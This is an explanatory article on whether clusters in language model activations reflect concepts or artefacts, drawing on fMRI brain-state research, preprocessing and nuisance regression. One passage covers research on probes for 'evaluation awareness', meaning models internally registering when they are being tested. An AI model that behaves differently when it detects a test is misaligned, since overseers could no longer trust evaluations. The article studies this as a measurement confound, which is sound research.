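# Do Clusters in a Language Model's Activations Track Concepts or Artefacts? A Comparison with Brain States in fMRI

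## Hidden states, clusters and confounds in brains and language models

At each of its layers, a language model computes a long vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activations come without labels, so people who want to know what a model represents often begin by using an algorithm to sort them into groups. Suppose the algorithm finds two groups, one mostly from true sentences and the other mostly from false ones. An analyst who names the groups "true" and "false", and says that the model has a latent state (an unobserved category that explains the data) for truth, needs to justify those names, because the algorithm only put nearby vectors together.

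Neuroscientists faced this question earlier, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They sort brain scans into recurring states and would like to name them after mental activities, but the states often track other things, such as who was in the scanner or how much that person moved. In *Nonparametric Modeling of Dynamic Functional Connectivity in fMRI Data*, Nielsen, Madsen and colleagues (2016) found states that tracked how the researchers had preprocessed the data more closely than the task people performed.

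### What an fMRI scan measures

When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, that part receives more fresh blood than it needs to replace the oxygen they use. Blood with oxygen affects a magnetic field differently from blood without it, and the scanner detects the change. This is the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which the scanner records repeatedly in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The signal is slow and faint, peaking four to six seconds after the neural activity and typically changing by less than 1% from its baseline, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026).

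Factors other than neural activity also change the BOLD signal. Breathing changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens blood vessels and shifts the signal across the whole brain, and even tiny head movements produce large false changes. The signal's link to neural activity is also looser than the textbook account suggests. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people and measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

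Much of the work on brain states uses functional connectivity, which is the correlation (or covariance) between the signals of different brain regions. *Multimodal Imaging of Dynamic Functional Connectivity* points out that two regions whose signals rise and fall together need not be driving one another. Dynamic functional connectivity is change in these correlations within a single scan. To look for it, researchers usually cut the scan into windows of 30 to 120 seconds, compute the correlations in each window, and cluster the results into states. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) surveyed 204 recent articles and found that 79% used some version of this sliding-window approach.

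### Activations and two ways to group them

A language model's activations can be read directly, without a scanner, because they are the numbers it computes with. In the simplest kind of network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The course page *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an output of 0.67. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer, listed in order, make up the layer's activation, which in a real model contains thousands of numbers.

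For a toy example, take a passage of eight sentences and pretend that each has an activation of only two numbers.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Second number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

K-means divides data into a number of clusters, k, that the analyst fixes in advance. With k = 2, it places two provisional centres, assigns each sentence to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Here it ends with sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a low cluster centred on (1.5, 1.5), and sentences 4, 6, 7 and 8 in a high cluster centred on (8, 7.75). The order of the sentences doesn't affect the clusters. K-means would also have returned two clusters if the eight points had been spread evenly.

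A hidden Markov model uses the order of the activations. It assumes that the passage moves through a sequence of latent states, that each state generates activations scattered around a typical value, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The fitting procedure estimates the typical values, the scatter and the chance of switching between states, then uses them to find the sequence of states that best explains the data.

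K-means put sentence 4 in the high cluster, but the hidden Markov model puts it in the low state, like its neighbours. Suppose the chance of switching state between sentences is 0.1. If sentence 4 belongs to the low state, the passage switches once, before sentence 6. If it belongs to the high state, the passage switches three times, and the two extra switches make the sequence 81 times less probable (0.9/0.1, squared). The activation of sentence 4 is closer to the high group, but that makes the high state only about four times as likely, assuming a standard deviation of 2 around the centres of the other sentences. The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about time, and neither has any information about what the sentences mean.

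The same table can represent the signals from two brain regions at eight moments. The correlation between them, called functional connectivity, is 0.97. Nearly all of this apparently tight coupling comes from the jump between low and high values. Among moments 1, 2, 3 and 5 alone, the correlation is zero. Anything that raised the signal in both regions at once, such as a deep breath, could produce the 0.97.

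Researchers have applied functional connectivity analysis to language models. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each neuron's values across successive tokens as a time series, correlates every pair of neurons in a layer, and uses the resulting matrix to predict how well the model handles the text.

### Three explanations of a cluster

Now suppose sentences 1 to 5 are false and 6 to 8 are true. The k-means clusters then match truth for every sentence except sentence 4. One explanation, which the analyst hopes is correct, is that the clusters reflect something the model computes about truth, the intended concept.

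But perhaps the true sentences came from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a chat forum. They would also differ in length, topic and format, any of which could produce the same clusters. The clusters would still reflect a real difference in how the model processes the two kinds of text, and only their name would be wrong. A variable other than the intended concept that could produce the same states is called a nuisance variable.

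The remaining possibility is that the clusters are a preprocessing artefact, created by the analyst. Suppose all eight activations lie near (9, 9), and a script subtracts the average from the first four but skips the rest. The first four now lie near (0, 0) and the others near (9, 9). K-means will find two well-separated clusters that were not in the network's original activations.

It is easy to mistake a format for a concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines the claim that models internally register when someone is testing them. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate test questions from ordinary user requests. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions and none of the user requests as evaluation. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests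 as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of those as evaluation, so it had learned to detect the format of benchmark questions.

When Devbunova trained a new probe on evaluation prompts and user requests in both formats, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. That suggests the activations carry information beyond format, but it may not be information about evaluation. All the user requests came from the ShareGPT collection and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the new probe could have learned to recognise the source.

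Prompt wording can confound results even when the concept is not in dispute. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a common method for finding a concept's direction in a model, subtracting the average activation under one set of prompts from the average under a contrasting set. Directions from two framings of the same concept were far less similar than directions from one framing computed on separate halves of the items. Similar directions from two halves of the data are therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the concept, because both halves share the same framing.

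These results come from supervised methods, where the analyst tells the algorithm what to look for. Clustering has no such guidance, so it tends to pick up whatever separates the activations most, and there is no particular reason for that to be the concept the analyst cares about.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

The things that can produce a cluster line up fairly well across the two fields.

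| In fMRI | In a language model | What a matching cluster reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Task the person performs | Concept, such as truth | The intended concept |
| Person scanned | Source dataset or problem | A lasting difference between sources |
| Head motion | Wording or length | A nuisance variable that changes from item to item |
| Separately cleaned scan block | Separately normalised prompt set | A preprocessing artefact |

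Laumann and colleagues describe a dataset in which nine people each performed five tasks on ten different days. Stable differences between people accounted for at least half of the variation in functional connectivity. Task effects shared across people accounted for about 5%, and task effects specific to each person accounted for about another 10%. An algorithm that clusters such data by its largest differences will therefore group scans by person well before it groups them by task. A language model's activations might similarly cluster by the dataset each text came from rather than by concept.

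A small effect can still be real. *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI* acknowledges that differences between people are much larger than changes within a session, but finds that these changes still carry information about behaviour. The 5% figure is therefore probably a reason to test the intended concept fairly, with the larger sources of variation held fixed.

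Head motion and prompt length correspond less closely. Head motion corrupts the measurement without changing the brain activity being measured, whereas a longer prompt changes what the network computes. Cleaner recording would therefore not remove the effect of length.

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows connectivity analysis from neuroscience to study the attention heads of language models, but calls the analogy "methodological only". A language model is much easier to study than a brain, as Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains. Researchers can record every neuron, without noise, for as many inputs as they like. They know all the weights and can switch off neurons or edit connections. A colleague elsewhere can examine exactly the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

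Because of these advantages, someone clustering activations has less reason than an fMRI researcher to leave confounds untested. If a cluster might reflect prompt format, the analyst can rewrite the prompts and run them again, as Devbunova did. An fMRI researcher cannot recreate the brain activity from an earlier scan and record it again without head movement. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using the accessibility of artificial networks to test neuroscience's standard tools, since there is little direct evidence that the tools find what they should.

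A language model's activations can be recorded exactly, but that does not establish what a cluster means. The analyst still chooses the prompt distribution, which is the mix of formats, lengths and topics in the prompts, and an unbalanced mix skews the clusters.

### Functional networks in language models

Some researchers have already applied fMRI tools directly to language models. One group used independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for finding networks in the brain. ICA models the recorded signals as mixtures of a smaller set of statistically independent sources. In fMRI, each source comes with a map of the voxels that take part in it, which neuroscientists call a functional network. K-means grouped sentences in the toy example, whereas ICA would group neurons that act together.

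Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They gave the models news, encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, extracted ten template networks from pooled samples, and checked whether similar networks appeared in individual samples. They counted two networks as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons. They chose this threshold because networks with that much overlap look alike to the eye, but this doesn't establish how much overlap to expect by chance.

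By this standard, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches and ChatGLM3-6B had 19, and five of ChatGLM3-6B's ten templates had no matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them. That could be right, but unstable networks in the larger model would also produce few matches, and the counts alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

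Their stronger evidence comes from switching neurons off. Masking the neurons in ten networks, less than 2% of GPT-2's total, cut its accuracy at classifying news from 86% to 56%, while masking a random 15% of neurons left it at 85%. So ICA does find neurons that matter, but it is less clear what they matter for. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same treatment cut accuracy on a two-way sentiment test from 84% to zero, when guessing would score about half. A model that scores zero on such a test has stopped giving usable answers, so the masking broke something much more general than sentiment. A better control would mask equally active neurons from outside the networks, since random neurons may do less.

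In a follow-up, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) used ICA to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. They rescaled each neuron's signal to a common mean and spread, explicitly following fMRI practice. They also report that the neurons assigned to a network can change with the text samples, so they ran ICA on many groups of samples and kept every neuron that any run selected. This is sensible for pruning, where keeping a spare neuron does little harm. But the variation is a reason for caution in naming a network after a function, because the network's membership depends partly on the prompt distribution.

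*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, uses functional networks to detect whether one model derives from another. It feeds both models the same Wikipedia text, extracts 64 networks from each, and compares their activity token by token, taking the best match among all 4,096 pairs. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version score 0.95. Two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch on other data, score only 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version. The method resembles recognising a person from a brain scan. The results are good evidence that the networks reflect a model's ancestry, but they don't show what any of the 64 networks does.

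## An fMRI study whose states followed preprocessing more than task

Nielsen and colleagues presented their study at a machine learning workshop in Montreal in December 2015 and posted it publicly the next month. The usual approach, sliding windows and k-means, required researchers to choose a window length and a number of states in advance. Nielsen and colleagues built a model that required neither choice. They tested it on recordings where they knew what each person had been doing, to find out what its states would follow.

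### The model

An ordinary hidden Markov model has a fixed number of latent states. Nielsen and colleagues used the infinite version, which has no limit on the number of states, and fitting it to the data determines how many are used. The model describes how latent states could have generated the data, and fitting it means inferring those states from the data.

The recipe starts by giving every state a weight, which sets how common it is overall. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction, v₁. That piece is the weight of state 1. Then break a fraction v₂ off what remains for state 2, and carry on:

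β₁ = v₁, β₂ = v₂(1 − v₁), β₃ = v₃(1 − v₂)(1 − v₁), and so on.

Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, γ) distribution, with mean 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the first three weights average 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The stick never runs out, but the later pieces are so small that a recording of a few hundred time points will probably contain only a handful of states.

Each state has a row of transition probabilities, so row 3 gives the chance of moving from state 3 to state 1, to state 2, and so on. The rows are random, but they all vary around the same weights β, and a second parameter, α, controls how closely they match β. A state with a large weight is therefore a likely destination from every state. Sharing the weights allows states to recur. If each row had its own separate set of destinations, nothing would lead the model back to a state it had already visited.

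Each state also has its own covariance matrix, which is its pattern of functional connectivity. Nielsen and colleagues described the brain at each moment with 14 numbers, so each matrix holds 14 variances and 91 covariances, which is a lot to estimate from a state that lasts a minute or two. The Wishart prior, a probability distribution over covariance matrices, keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when a state has few time points.

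Finally, the model draws the 14 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with the current state's covariance matrix. A scaling term multiplies the matrix so that the states don't depend on how large the signals are. Suppose two components each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 in one stretch of the scan, then variances of 4 and a covariance of 2 in another. The correlation is 0.5 in both. The scaling term lets the model use one state for both stretches, where it would otherwise tend to use two.

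Preprocessing can easily leave one part of a scan with larger signals than another, and the scaling term keeps that difference from creating states. The term can't correct for preprocessing that changes some components more than others, because that alters the correlations.

### The experiment and its results

The data came from 29 people, scanned while tapping their fingers and while resting. A blinking light showed participants which hand to tap with, and the scanner took 240 images over about ten minutes, one every 2.49 seconds. In *Angular Central Gaussian and Watson Mixture Models*, Olsen, Ortvald and colleagues later analysed what appears to be the same tapping experiment.

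Nielsen and colleagues reduced the scans to components, each a spatial pattern with its own signal over time, and kept 14. They cleaned each person's data in four separate blocks, and that choice greatly affected what they could conclude.

They compared models by predictive likelihood, which is how probable a model fitted to part of the data makes data it wasn't fitted to. Fitting the noise in the training data doesn't improve this score, because new data contain different noise. The measure also allows a fair comparison with a one-state model, which treats connectivity as constant by using a single covariance matrix for the whole scan.

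The same measure can classify a new recording as tapping or rest, by checking whether a model fitted to tapping or one fitted to rest makes the recording more probable. Across people, this distinguished task from rest in about 26 of 28 comparisons, where guessing would get 14. But models with several states almost never did better than models with one. Tapping and rest differ in average connectivity in a way that generalises across people, and modelling change over time added almost nothing to telling them apart.

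(Even this difference may not be entirely about tapping. Someone who taps on cue is also watching a light. If participants had no light to watch while they rested, visual activity could account for part of the success.)

Nielsen and colleagues then fitted a single model to the pooled data from all the people and both conditions. On average it used 3.28 states per person for tapping and 3.60 for rest. Almost every state belonged to only one condition, but the states had higher mutual information with the person and with the preprocessing block than with the task. An analyst who looked only at the split by condition would probably have named them tapping states and resting states. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that differences between people and in preprocessing drive the number of states, which "questions how we in general interpret dynamic FC" (functional connectivity).

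### How pure states can follow the person

States can belong cleanly to tapping or rest and still be more closely related to the person than to the task. If a state is pure, you can infer the task from it. But knowing the task may barely help you predict the state, because each person could have a different state for the same task.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about a label, and one bit halves the number of possibilities. The states can therefore give at most 1 bit about tapping versus rest, which has two possibilities. Identifying one person out of 29 takes 4.86 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 29), and identifying one block out of 116 (29 people with four blocks each) takes 6.86 bits.

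Here are three imaginary outcomes, assuming that each person has two tapping blocks and two resting blocks, all of equal length.

| What the states are | Number of states | Bits about task | Bits about person | Bits about block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for tapping and one for rest, shared by everyone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One per person in each condition | 58 | 1 | 4.86 | 5.86 |
| One per block | 116 | 1 | 4.86 | 6.86 |

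The states are perfectly pure in every row, so purity can't distinguish the rows. Only the top row contains what most people would mean by a tapping state, a pattern that recurs in different people's brains when they do the same thing. The middle row is also plausible, because hidden Markov models fitted to fMRI sometimes collapse to a single state per person. *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI* examines this problem, which it calls "model stasis".

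Task's lower rank doesn't by itself show that it had a weak effect. States as pure as the ones Nielsen and colleagues found must carry nearly the full 1 bit of information about task, so its score was already close to the maximum. The score for person had only to exceed 1 bit to rank higher, which is equivalent to narrowing 29 candidates down to about 14.

The result still implies that different people were using substantially different states. If everyone had shared the same states and used them about equally, the information about person would have been close to zero, but it was more than the information about task. This part of the study's conclusion holds up well. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton's 2024 survey of the field discusses a consistent finding from repeated scans of nine people, whose stable individual differences outweighed the effects of tasks.

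### The trouble with the preprocessing label

The evidence about preprocessing is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues appear to have used the block as the preprocessing label, so all the time points cleaned together share a label. But each block comes from one person in one condition, so the block determines both the person and the task. The states therefore can't have less mutual information with the block than with the person or the task, and preprocessing had to rank first or tie for first.

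The middle row of the table shows how misleading this can be. The states there depend only on the participant and the task, not on preprocessing, yet the block label still gets the highest score, 5.86 bits.

A better measure is conditional mutual information, which is how much information the block adds about the state once the person and task are known. In the table's three rows it is 0, 0 and 1 bit. With two blocks per condition it cannot exceed 1 bit, because a time point from a known person and task can only have come from one of two blocks.

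Even a full bit wouldn't settle the question, because the scanner also recorded the blocks at different times. Between one resting block and the next, a person may get drowsy or shift their head position, and the scanner may drift. Any of these changes could give the two blocks different states, even after perfect cleaning.

Preprocessing is still a plausible cause. Cleaning usually involves estimating unwanted signals and subtracting them. If an analyst does this separately in each block, the estimates will differ, and so may the correlations that remain. If each block ended up with at least one state of its own, the two tapping blocks would account for at least two of the 3.28 tapping states. A master's thesis from the same university, *Modelling Dynamic Functional Brain Connectivity* (2015), also raised the suspicion that preprocessing and the reduction to components have a "huge impact"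 on conclusions. But the thesis left this for others to investigate, and the mutual information that Nielsen and colleagues reported can't confirm that suspicion.

An analyst could easily make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose they take true and false statements from several datasets, and normalise the activations from each dataset's true statements and false statements separately. The label for the normalisation batch would then identify both the dataset and the truth value, so it would have at least as much mutual information with the clusters as either "dataset" or "truth", whatever effect the normalisation had.

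### What would isolate preprocessing

The way to find out what cleaning does is to clean the same recording in two ways. Nielsen and colleagues' data would suit this well. An analyst could clean each recording as a whole, clean it again in separate blocks, and fit the same model to both versions. The person, the task, the drowsiness and the scanner drift are identical in the two versions, so states that appear only after block-by-block cleaning must come from the cleaning. (The analyst should also fit the model several times to each version, since fits from different random starting points can disagree.)

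A variation would be to move the boundary between blocks by a minute and clean the data again. If the switch between states moves with the boundary, the cleaning is causing it. Otherwise, the cause is more likely something that happened in the scanner.

*Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity* used the same basic design. The study put the same scans through 12 preprocessing pipelines and computed functional connectivity for each version, both over the whole scan and in 62 overlapping windows of 43.2 seconds. It also built four artificial datasets from nuisance processes, and compared their connectivity matrices, which contained only the nuisance, with the matrices from each pipeline. An analyst can use this comparison to see how much of a given nuisance remains after a given method of cleaning, which they can't learn from a block label.

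The size of the effect may depend heavily on which pipelines are compared. *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* reports that the choice of pipeline changes connectivity estimates even after adjustment for scanning site and individual. Most of that variation came from one pipeline, NIAK, which is no longer maintained, while a standard frequency filter made little difference. However, these results concern the strength of connections, and a pipeline could weaken connections everywhere without creating new states.

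### Whether the group's later work changed the conclusion

In an earlier conference poster with Josefine Korzen, *The Infinite Wishart Mixture Model*, Mørup and Madsen (2014) found states that were "mainly subject specific". They analysed 30 people who had rested with their eyes closed for 20 minutes. Their model grouped windows of data by covariance and, like the later one, learned the number of states. When they let the model assign each image separately instead of using windows, each person switched between states much more, so the result depended partly on the window length.

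The number of states also depended on the model. The 2015 master's thesis compared two infinite hidden Markov models, a simple one and one with many more parameters. On artificial data generated by the complex model, the simple model found many states. On real scans, the simple model found several states, but the complex model described the data better with only one. The simple model may therefore have needed extra states to fit structure it could not otherwise describe. The thesis acknowledges that the single state could also result from reducing the data to fewer dimensions. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about treating 3.28 and 3.60 as counts of anything in the brain.

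Later studies found better evidence that connectivity changes during a scan. Nielsen, Madsen and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Dynamic Functional Connectivity using a Wishart Mixture Model*, used many resting scans of one person, so differences between people couldn't produce the states. The scans were collected over 18 months, and all the sessions were corrected for head motion together. They fitted models to random sets of five sessions and tested them on the remaining sessions. Models with several states predicted the new sessions better than a one-state model at every window length except the shortest, which was a single image. The advantage was largest with windows of about 30 seconds.

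This fits poorly with the 2014 poster, where switching was most visible without windows. But the two studies used different data and tested models differently. The 2017 test is more demanding, because a fitted model can switch states often even when the switching doesn't help predict a new scan.

The 2017 paper argues that states driven by noise are unlikely to generalise to new sessions, while acknowledging that this needs checking. The argument is fair for noise that happens once, but people breathe and move their heads in every session, so a state produced by head movement could generalise very well. The researchers took steps to remove motion from the signals, but predictive likelihood can't show whether they removed enough of it.

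The group treated the question most fully in *Predictive assessment of models for dynamic functional connectivity* (*NeuroImage*, 2018), where they applied predictive likelihood to several popular models, using resting fMRI and a face recognition experiment that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Dynamic models predicted both datasets better than static ones. In the earlier study, extra states had almost never helped, though the use of a finger-tapping experiment rather than resting fMRI may explain some of the difference. The earlier warning about interpretation still applied, because window lengths and assumptions about how states generate data had a large effect on which states the models found, and therefore on what researchers would conclude about the brain.

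Those two studies support the claim that connectivity changes over time, but they don't justify the names given to the states. Neither tested whether preprocessing had produced the states in the finger-tapping data.

Olsen and colleagues returned to finger tapping with models that use the timing of signals in different regions and ignore their strength. They settled on four states. In their more flexible model, all four separated the brain's movement and touch areas from the rest, and two were specific to one hemisphere, which is encouraging because each hand is controlled mainly by the opposite hemisphere. But they chose the number of states by fitting the models to the first half of every person's scan and testing them on the second half. A state peculiar to one person could easily pass that test, because the same person is in both halves. They also did not check whether the states changed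 when the tapping hand did, leaving that to future studies. In a thesis covering this line of work, *Uncovering Brain Dynamics Using Directional Statistics and Functional Neuroimaging Data*, Olsen (2025) reports that the newer models are generally reliable, but on only a few datasets.

Another test of whether states are meaningful is whether they predict facts about people that the model was never given. In *Evaluating Models of Dynamic Functional Connectivity Using Predictive Classification Accuracy*, Nielsen, Levin-Schwartz and colleagues used six kinds of hidden Markov model to try to distinguish 101 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder from 91 healthy people. The results were mostly discouraging. The number of states made little difference, so one was enough. Most of the useful signal came from how individual components behaved, and much less came from the functional connectivity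 between them.

Nielsen's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Temporal Dynamics in Functional Brain Connectivity* (2018), also reports a study of a large group of healthy people, in which the timing of state changes had almost no association with higher cognitive traits. The thesis ends by calling for better models that can account for noise and differences between people, both of which were problems in the finger-tapping study.

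## Preparing the data: what cleaning removes and what it adds

Researchers clean fMRI data to remove the effects of head movement, breathing and heartbeat before they look for brain states. Cleaning usually leaves some of those effects behind and can add structure that wasn't in the recording. People who cluster a language model's activations have no scanner noise to remove, but they still choose a layer, subtract averages and rescale, and these choices can change the clusters too.

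### The usual steps in fMRI

Cleaning starts with realignment. Software shifts and rotates each brain image until it lines up with a reference image, so that each voxel covers the same piece of tissue in every image. This produces six numbers per image, three for shifts and three for rotations. Realignment doesn't undo the changes that movement caused in the signal itself.

Framewise displacement measures how much a person moved by combining the changes in the same six numbers from one image to the next into a single distance. *Brain cognition gaps reveal associations with dopamine*, for example, flags every image with a displacement above 0.2 mm. In *Evaluation of confound regression strategies for the mitigation of micromovement artifact*, Lydon-Staley, Ciric and colleagues (2019) point out that even movements of 0.1 mm can alter measured connectivity. Motion tends to make connections between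 nearby regions look stronger and sometimes makes those between distant regions look weaker. Early studies of brain development reported that connectivity changed with age differently depending on the distance between regions. Later work showed that head motion had substantially inflated this effect, because children move more than adults.

Next comes nuisance regression, which subtracts from each voxel's signal the best-fitting multiple of an unwanted signal. If x is the voxel's signal and n is the nuisance signal, both with a mean of zero, the cleaned signal is

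x − bn, where b = (n·x)/(n·n).

For n, analysts use the six movement numbers, often expanded to 24 by adding their rates of change and squares. They also use average signals from white matter and the fluid around the brain, where they expect little neural activity, or components that an algorithm has labelled as noise.

Censoring discards the images with too much motion, or fills them in from their neighbours. Gaps are a problem for dynamic connectivity because they break up the sequence of time points and leave some windows with fewer images than others. In the survey by Laumann and colleagues, only 32% of articles on dynamic connectivity used censoring, although it is part of the most effective known combination of cleaning steps for ordinary, whole-scan connectivity.

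The other part of that combination reduces the global signal, the average over the whole brain. Global signal regression treats this average as a nuisance signal and subtracts it in the same way. This removes much of the effect of breathing and movement, but also any neural activity that is equally widespread. Laumann and colleagues cite a finding that global signal regression was the most effective way to remove differences between drowsy and alert states. That helps researchers studying thought, but it would remove the differences that a study of sleepiness needs to measure.

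Global signal regression also changes the correlations for purely mathematical reasons. Afterwards, the regional signals sum to zero at every moment, so some must fall whenever others rise. With only two regions, the correlation would be exactly −1 whatever the original signals were. The effect is much weaker with hundreds of regions, but it still makes negative correlations hard to interpret.

### How much motion remains

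Lydon-Staley and colleagues compared 12 combinations of these steps on scans of 393 people aged 8 to 22. They had already excluded anyone who moved a lot, so they were testing how well cleaning handles very small movements. They cut each six-minute scan into 11 overlapping one-minute windows.

How well cleaning removed the effects of motion depended on the measure. After cleaning, the amount by which individual connections fluctuated had almost no relation to motion, with median correlations of 0.04 to 0.05. But people who moved more still tended to have lower modularity, which is how clearly the brain divides into groups of strongly connected regions. This was true under all 12 cleaning pipelines, with correlations from −0.15 to −0.50. The pipelines that regressed out only the motion estimates did worst, and those that included global signal regression generally did best.

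The ranking changed again for how often regions switched between groups, which is probably the measure closest to switching between states. ICA-AROMA, a noise-labelling algorithm, had performed well in earlier tests on whole-scan connectivity, but here it left more than 8% of regions with motion-related switching rates. The movement-only pipelines looked good on this measure, but Lydon-Staley and colleagues caution that it depends on finding the groups properly, which those pipelines did badly. A pipeline that worked for another kind of analysis therefore may not suit a state analysis.

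These tests also lack a ground truth, because nobody knows what each person's connectivity would have been without movement. A weaker correlation with motion could therefore mean that the cleaning removed real brain activity.

*Nuisance effects and the limitations of nuisance regression in dynamic functional connectivity* (Nalci, Rao and Liu, 2019) looks at changes within individual scans, which are more relevant to states that come and go than the differences between people that Lydon-Staley's team studied. Nalci and colleagues computed the correlation between pairs of regions in windows of about a minute, using 104 scans of 27 people. They then checked whether these correlations rose and fell with the size of nuisance signals, including head motion, breathing, heart rate and the global signal.

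The relationship was often present, and regression weakened it only a little. The average absolute correlation was 0.37 before regression and 0.31 after it. The share of individually significant relationships fell from 24% to 14%, when chance would produce about 5%. Part of the 0.31 is due to chance, because estimates from overlapping windows change slowly and two unrelated slow series often correlate by accident. But the average was still well above what Nalci and colleagues got from unrelated simulated series.

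### Why regression leaves so much behind

Nalci and colleagues explain their result with geometry. If two signals are treated as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. In their example, the signals start 135 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.7. Adding the same nuisance to both pulls the arrows towards it and shrinks the angle. The smallest nuisance leaves an angle of 95 degrees (a correlation of −0.09) and the largest leaves 47 degrees (0.68). The underlying relationship between the two regions stays the same, but an analyst would see the correlation change and might well classify the two conditions as separate brain states.

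Regression would remove the contamination if the recorded nuisance were an exact copy of it, but the record is usually rough. For example, a movement record can have the right timing but the wrong shape for the movement's effect on the signal. In another of their examples, 94% of the recorded nuisance (measured by its squared length) points in a direction unrelated to either brain signal, so regression removes only 6% of what it would with a perfect record. The size of the recorded nuisance still rises and falls with the contamination, so connectivity continues to vary with that size.

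A weak correlation between the nuisance and brain signals doesn't show that connectivity is unaffected by the nuisance. In 22% of the cases where connectivity strongly followed the size of a nuisance signal, that signal explained less than about 2% of the variance in the brain regions.

Regressing prompt length out of activations has the same limit, since it removes only what rises or falls in proportion to length. If longer prompts also make the activations more scattered, or make two neurons more strongly correlated, that difference stays in the data. A hidden Markov model that gives each state its own covariance matrix could easily fit it as a separate state.

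### When one step undoes another

Regressing a nuisance signal out of a scan leaves the cleaned signal uncorrelated with it over the whole scan, but not necessarily within a shorter window. Suppose the nuisance at four moments is 1, −1, 1, −1 and the cleaned signal is 1, −1, −1, 1. Their correlation is zero over all four moments, but 1 over the first two and −1 over the last two. As Lindquist (2024) argues in *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing*, cutting cleaned data into windows can bring back what the cleaning removed.

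Running the regression separately in each window only reduced the average relationship with nuisance size from 0.31 to 0.30 when Nalci and colleagues tried it. The inaccurate nuisance records were probably the bigger problem in their data.

The order of the steps matters as well. Describe a signal by two numbers, the first of which is its amount of head motion, and start with (1, 1). Removing the motion leaves (0, 1). Now remove a slow scanner drift that overlaps with motion and points along the diagonal. The drift's share of (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The motion has come back with its sign reversed. Fitting motion and drift together avoids this. (With only two numbers nothing would be left, but a real scan has hundreds of time points.)

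*Aberrant dynamic minimal spanning tree parameters within default mode network*, a study of autism, acknowledges that its pipeline ran regression and frequency filtering separately and so may have this problem. *Brain cognition gaps reveal associations with dopamine* avoided it by combining the two in one step. According to *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning*, a clinical review, the order of the steps can affect which brain networks emerge from the same raw data.

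Adding more nuisance signals is risky because regression also removes some real signal. *Is fMRI "noise" really noise?* found recognisable brain networks in the variance that standard cleaning removes. Regressing out simulated nuisance signals unrelated to the true noise also removed data with network structure. Lydon-Staley's team tested up to 36 nuisance signals for 120 images. Even 36 random signals would remove about 30% of the variance from 120 independent time points, and probably more from a real scan, where successive images resemble each other.

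*Is fMRI "noise" really noise?* proposes checking a nuisance signal by scrambling its timing while keeping its frequencies, then measuring how much variance the scrambled version removes. If the real signal removes no more than that, there's little reason to think it is removing noise. Someone who subtracts a "length direction" from activations could similarly compare it with random directions.

### Choices before clustering activations

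A language model has dozens of layers, and the analyst has to pick one or more. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) used layer 24 of Mistral-7B, about three quarters of the way up, because preliminary probes were most accurate between the middle of the network and the 90% mark. This is a sensible way to choose, but measuring accuracy requires labels. If an analyst picks the layer where the clusters best match truth, the match will look better than it should, and only testing on new prompts can give a fair estimate.

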